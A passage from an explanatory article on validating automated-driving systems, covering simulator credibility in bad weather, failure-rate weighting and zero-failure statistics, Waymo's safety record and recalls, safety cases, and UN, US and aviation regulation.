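Engstle (2023), in *Adverse Weather Conditions in the Validation of ADAS/AD Sensors*, notes that certification tests usually take place only in good weather. A simulator validated only in good weather and light rain may be unreliable in heavy fog, where track tests are hardest to arrange, because an error too small to measure in mild weather can become very large as conditions worsen.

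Suppose a simulator's fog is too thin, with an extinction coefficient 20 per cent below the true value. At a visibility of 1,000 metres, an object 40 metres away keeps 89 per cent of its contrast in reality and 91 per cent in the simulator, a difference that hardly any test would detect. At a visibility of 50 metres, the same error in the coefficient leaves the simulated object with 15 per cent of its contrast, over 60 per cent more than the 9 per cent that the real object keeps.

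New effects also appear as the weather gets worse. In a drizzle, the wipers may keep the lens clean, so a simulator that leaves out water on the lens still matches reality. In a downpour, that water can affect the image more than anything else does. Similarly, tyres grip a damp road fairly well until the water is deep enough to lift them, and no number of tests in shallower water can validate the simulator beyond that depth.

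Mild weather also produces few failures to fill the two-by-two table of simulated and real outcomes. If 100 paired runs all pass in both simulation and reality, the agreement is perfect, but the runs don't show whether the simulator would predict a real failure. The team should run paired tests at several severity levels, up to the worst it can produce safely, and plot the simulator's error against severity. If the error grows towards the severe end, simulated results beyond the last checked level can only suggest what might go wrong there.

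### What regulators ask of a simulator

In 2021, the UN's vehicle regulators set out the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM), which combines virtual tests with track tests, road tests, audits and in-service monitoring. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, of August 2022, specifies how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and part of it covers the credibility of simulation tools.

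Both cover five properties of the tool: its capability, its accuracy, the correctness of its data and algorithms, its usability, and its fitness for the purpose. The manufacturer has to describe how it manages its models and data and who operates them. It also has to show that the software computes its models correctly (verification) and that the models match physical tests (validation), and to characterise the remaining uncertainty. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, the UN guidelines also require a justification for any extrapolation beyond the validated scenarios. A manufacturer that validated its simulated fog at 200 metres of visibility would have to justify relying on its results at 50 metres.

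Credibility is a weaker notion than validity. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) quotes a definition of credibility as the quality that leads people to believe or trust the results, and concludes that nobody can produce it objectively. Evidence of validity can only support it. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to assessing credibility and finds them "largely declarative", because they rely on what the model's supplier reports and offer few ways to verify it independently. This is a particular weakness when a carmaker buys its sensor models from another company.

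The approaches also assess models one at a time, although errors can arise in the connections between them. Suppose a camera model and a vehicle model have both passed validation, but the simulator draws each image from the vehicle's position 50 milliseconds earlier. At 50 km/h, every object then appears 70 centimetres too far away, and validating each model separately would not reveal this error.

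An authority can rely less on the manufacturer's claims by choosing some scenarios itself. If the manufacturer submits its simulated results for these scenarios before someone else drives them on a track, in the worst weather the approval is meant to cover, the manufacturer cannot tune the simulator to match the track results.

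## Deciding whether the tests are enough

Once a team knows how far it can trust its simulator, chamber and track, it has to combine the failure rates for each condition on its list into one decision. A system that performs well in clear weather and poorly in fog can be acceptable or dangerous, depending on how often the car drives in fog.

### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

Let wᵢ be the share of operation that takes place in condition i, and pᵢ the failure rate in that condition. The total failure rate is

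P = Σ wᵢ·pᵢ

The shares have to add up to 1, so every trip must belong to exactly one condition. Suppose a car meets three kinds of weather:

| Condition | Share of trips | Failure rate | Failures per million trips overall | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Rain | 9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Dense fog | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 85% |
| All | 100% | about 1.2 in 100,000 | 11.8 | 100% |

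Removing every clear-weather failure would lower the total by only 8 per cent, while halving the failure rate in fog would lower it by 42 per cent. The total also depends heavily on the weather records. If fog covers 2 per cent of trips instead of 1, the total rises by about 85 per cent, although the car has not changed.

The rate for fog has to be an average over the fog that the cars will meet, so a team that ran most of its fog tests near the point of failure must reweight the results, as in importance sampling. If the team states an upper limit for each of the three rates with 95 per cent confidence, the chance that all three limits hold may be as low as 85 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all three, it needs about 98.3 per cent confidence in each.

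The team could instead exclude dense fog from the operating domain. If the cars then never drove in fog, the remaining trips would have 1.8 failures per million, about 6.5 times fewer than before. However, the monitor now has to recognise the fog, and any foggy trip it misses still has the old failure rate for fog. Missing one foggy trip in ten would add 1 failure per million trips, more than clear weather contributes. To keep this addition below a tenth of the fog-free rate, the monitor may miss at most 1.8 per cent of foggy trips.

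Even that figure is probably too optimistic, because a monitor tends to miss sudden or patchy fog, which also gives the car the least time to react. Pulling over is also risky. If another vehicle hits one in every 10,000 cars that pull over in fog, this adds another failure per million trips.

### What driving without a failure proves

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

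n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails on fewer than one foggy trip in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 foggy trips without a failure. To show that it fails on fewer than one clear-weather trip in a million, the team needs about 3 million. In general, ruling out a failure rate of p or higher takes about 3/p trips if none fail, 4.7/p if one fails and 6.3/p if two fail.

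*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the fleet were as safe as human drivers. The paper concludes that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release.

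When they wrote, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its total at the end of March was just over 220 million, according to its June update. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of them apparently its fault. The most recent happened in Dallas in August, after the count ended. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human figure. Ignoring both deaths because others were at fault would be too lenient, since the human figure includes victims of other people's mistakes. But counting both against Waymo is harsh, because national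 statistics count each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show whether its death rate is lower than the human one.

The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes where 58 would be expected. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, found in July 2026 that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. These results are strong evidence about average driving on surface streets in the places compared.

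Waymo's crash record over 271 million miles is weak evidence about safety in rare weather. Suppose the cars drove 0.1 per cent of those miles, or 271,000, in dense fog and seriously injured nobody there. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate would still be one serious crash in every 90,000 miles of fog, about 50 times the average rate of the human drivers in Waymo's comparison. Crashes at that rate in fog would add only 0.01 per million miles to the overall rate, too little to notice. Waymo's dashboard breaks the results down by city and type of crash, but not by weather.

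Almost 60 per cent of the miles come from Phoenix and Los Angeles, and none of the five cities in the count gets regular snow. Waymo also suspends service in some storms, which removes the worst weather from the record. The San Antonio flood would not appear in these figures, because the city is not one of the five and nobody was hurt.

Crash statistics can also miss the hazard of closed freeway lanes. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a post on a car-enthusiast site, Waymo's recall filing describes eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California's DMV nevertheless called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

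### Coverage, and when to stop

A team can report the share of its listed conditions that have at least one test or, more strictly, the share of pairs or triples of conditions that it has tested together. Neither measures how well the car did. If the car passes a single test in a cell of the grid, its failure rate in that cell could still be as high as 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Conventional software testing also measures how much of the program the tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is nearly useless for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

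The number of runs a condition needs depends on how often the condition occurs in operation. Suppose freezing fog occurs on one trip in 100,000. If the car always failed in it, freezing fog would add 10 failures per million trips, as much as dense fog does in the table above. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent, so freezing fog would add at most 0.1 failures per million trips. The team can then stop testing freezing fog and use its remaining test days on conditions that could add more failures. The 300 runs need to be varied, because 300 repetitions of one scene would give little more evidence than a single run.

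A team could test all 960 combinations in the example winter domain and still learn nothing about conditions the list omits, such as a burst water main. To learn about those, it has to sample from another source, such as randomly chosen trips in real operation.

The team can use the rate at which new types of failure appear to help decide when to stop testing. If the team has observed N random trips, and f₁ types of failure have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next trip reveals a new type is roughly f₁/N. This is the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose 10,000 trips produced 40 types of failure, 12 of which occurred only once. The chance of a new type is then about 12 in 10,000 per trip. At that rate, a fleet making half a million trips a week would have about 600 failures a week of types the team had never seen.

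The estimate holds only if the test trips resemble future operation, so it can't be based on failures found by a search program or on trips from a single dry summer. It also depends on how engineers classify the failures. If they label every failure "late braking", they will never record a new type.

A firmer check is to freeze the list of known types and observe a fixed number of further trips. If none of 3,000 random trips shows a new type, the team can be 95 per cent confident that unknown types appear in fewer than one in 1,000 trips. The team has to choose the number of trips beforehand and accept the result. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 trips has a 5 per cent chance of showing no new type, so a team that runs up to ten batches has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one such result.

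### The safety case

Companies increasingly write a safety case because no single number covers everything the decision depends on. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operating domain. Smaller claims support it, and each needs evidence from one of the tests described above.

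| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog affects at most 1% of trips | Weather records for the service area, fleet logs | Expansion to a foggier city |
| The monitor recognises dense fog in time | Ramps with gradual and sudden fog, chamber runs | Denser or more abrupt fog banks than any tested |
| In rain, the car fails on at most 1 trip in 100,000 | Simulation, corrected with paired track runs | An effect that the simulator lacks, such as water on the lens |
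| The software is fast enough in the car | Bench tests at high temperature | A larger network after an update |
| The list omits few conditions that matter | Random trips without an unlisted condition | Trips from only one season |

The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it can be wrong even when every measurement is correct. For example, an airport's fog record may be accurate but still be a poor guide to fog at a river bridge 15 kilometres away. If the argument is written down, a reviewer can find this step and question it. The last column is also useful because it lists the events that should lead the team to reopen the case.

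The weakness of a safety case is that the company making the claim also selects the evidence. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence against each claim, including failed tests and abandoned test plans, and ask what result would have led the company to delay release. Waymo judges readiness by its safety case and describes its crash record as "retrospective validation".

### What regulators accept

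The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. They are due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One, now UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country must adopt into its own law, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

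According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release. The session report on GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative told the forum in March that both drafts relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to justify much of its own test plan. This flexibility suits systems with very different domains, but two authorities may judge the same evidence differently. Guidance on defining the domain, structuring the safety case and running confirmatory tests was still under revision in September.

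In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve cars before sale. NHTSA steps in afterwards with crash reporting, investigations and recalls. It can also exempt unusual vehicles from the standards, as it did for the purpose-built robotaxis of Amazon's Zoox. The UN's technical regulation would bind American manufacturers only after a US rulemaking. States can set their own conditions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California will keep its freeway restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

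Aviation authorities approve the design before use, and for the most serious failures they can't rely on testing alone. On large airliners, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this through testing would take 3 billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Authorities therefore also require a disciplined development process, with assurance levels that start at A, the strictest.

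Bezzecchi and colleagues compare how the two main authorities fit learned components into this system. EASA writes general guidance first. It initially accepts learned components only below levels A and B, and only if engineers trained them offline on labelled examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects. It agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision.

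The planned joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, covers only levels C and D in its first version. The FAA is concerned that it focuses more on the development process than on the finished component, and wants measured properties such as expected error and sensitivity to changed inputs. EASA asks for mathematical bounds on the error with unseen data, but its own MLEAP project found such bounds too loose to be useful for deep networks. For now, an applicant will probably have to rely mainly on tests to support claims about error on unseen data.

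### After each update

The 3/p rule assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list post quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Fortune that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles. If a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter and gets new software every month, each version covers about 17 million miles. A version with no deaths over that distance could still have a death rate 16 times the human one.

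The team needs tests that show which earlier results still hold after an update. Without them, it would have to either start over with each version, which discards too much evidence, or pool the results from all versions and assume that no update did harm.

| Change | Rerun | Can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | All severity ramps, monitor thresholds, known failures, a fresh random sample | Weather frequencies, tyre and brake checks |
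| Same network, new chip or compiler | Accuracy on the new chip, in good and bad conditions; timing and heat tests | Weather frequencies, chamber measurements of the sensors |
| New camera or new position | Sensor model checks, chamber runs, every test that uses images | Road friction data |
| New city | Frequencies, local recordings, search for unlisted conditions | Bench timing, if the software is the same |
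| New rule in the planner | All closed-loop tests, including clear weather | Detector scores on recorded data |

EASA expects an impact analysis whenever the computer platform changes, to determine which parts of the assurance need to be reassessed. Retraining requires rerunning the broadest set of tests, because it can change every parameter in the network.

The old and new versions should run the same scenarios. If the new version fixes 30 failures in 10,000 scenarios and introduces 10, it fails less often overall, but the team still has to examine the 10 new failures, since one might be a missed pedestrian whom the old version always detected.

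Waymo's freeway problems show how hard it can be to confirm a repair. Incidents in May 2026 led to corrective action and a restriction on freeway rides, which returned gradually from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its tests of the repair were too narrow or something else had changed. In general, a repair should be tested on the original incident and on new variants of it.

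Another recall shows how to choose such variants. In May, a Waymo stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and rolled forward into a collision. AutoSpies reports that the company began sending out the repair in mid-September. If a test only repeats this crash, a fix could pass by remembering the officer just long enough for that traffic to clear. The team should vary how long traffic hides the officer, where the officer stands, and whether the signal changes while the officer is hidden.

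Once engineers have worked on a failure, the scenario belongs in a set of known failures that every later version must pass, but it can no longer help estimate the failure rate. If a car fails one of 300 scenarios and the team repairs that failure, passing the same 300 doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The car would have to pass 300 new scenarios to show that.

Reusing a fixed test set to choose between models makes its results less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 1,000 images, and each version truly misses 5 per cent of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, chance alone will make the best one appear to miss about 3.7 per cent. The team picks that version and reports 3.7 per cent, but it still misses 5 per cent on the road. Versions trained on similar data share many errors, which reduces the effect,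 but it grows if engineers study the misses and adjust the next version to fix them. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that teams must carefully control the evaluation of several models on one test set, or they may invalidate the guarantees about unseen data.

The team can keep a test set that the developers never see, and have someone else run it and report only "pass" or "fail". If up to 20 versions may attempt it, and the first to pass goes into service, the number of scenarios a version must pass without a failure roughly doubles, from 3/p to ln(20/0.05)/p, or about 6/p. This calculation no longer holds once the developers learn which scenarios failed, so those scenarios should move to the set of known failures and be replaced with new recordings.
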